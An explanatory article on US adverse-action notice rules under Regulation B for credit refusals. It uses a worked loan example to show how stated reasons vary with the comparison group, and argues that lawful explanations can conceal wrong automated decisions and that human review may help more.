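In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send an *adverse-action notice*. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. The rule covers both human and automated decisions. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

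The regulation's official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that more than four are unlikely to help. It lets lenders choose the reasons in different ways. For example, they can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for people who only just qualified or for all applicants.

These methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. Suppose that people who only just qualify for the loan earn £50,000 and owe £20,000 on average. Compared with them, the applicant gets 0.8 fewer points for income but loses fewer points for debt, so the reason is income. If the applicant is instead compared with all applicants, who earn £32,000 and owe £8,000 on average, the shortfall is 0.08 points on income and 0.42 on debt, so the main reason is debt.

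The commentary also allows a notice to name a factor without saying how it counted against the applicant. "Income" can therefore be an acceptable reason, although the applicant can't tell from it how much more they would need to earn.

### Lawful explanations of wrong decisions

An explanation can satisfy these rules without revealing that the decision was wrong. SmarterArticles describes three works from 2026 on this problem. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber reviewed research meant to connect the law with explanation methods and found that most of it fails to do so. Górski argues that technical explanations amount to a "regulatory fiction". Three researchers in Germany showed that, for mathematical reasons, the most popular explanation methods can't tell people whether the decision about them was wrong.

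In the loan example, suppose the applicant owes only £5,000, but the lender's records say £15,000. Based on those records, the model would still have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been £40,000. An applicant who relied on this explanation might spend years trying to earn more, although with the correct debt on record they would have scored 0.2 and got the loan at once. A lender could prevent this by listing the values it used, so that the applicant could spot the mistake.

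The other possibility is that the records are right but the applicant would have repaid the loan. A more detailed explanation of the model wouldn't reveal this, because it would only show how the model reached its wrong prediction. The applicant would need evidence from outside the model, such as how often it wrongly refuses people like them, or whether equally accurate models would have approved them.

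For this kind of mistake, the right to a human review may help people more than the right to an explanation, since a reviewer can consider evidence the model never used. But a reviewer who sees the model's refusal first may need less evidence to agree with it, as people did when they saw recommendations in Benk and Miller's experiment.
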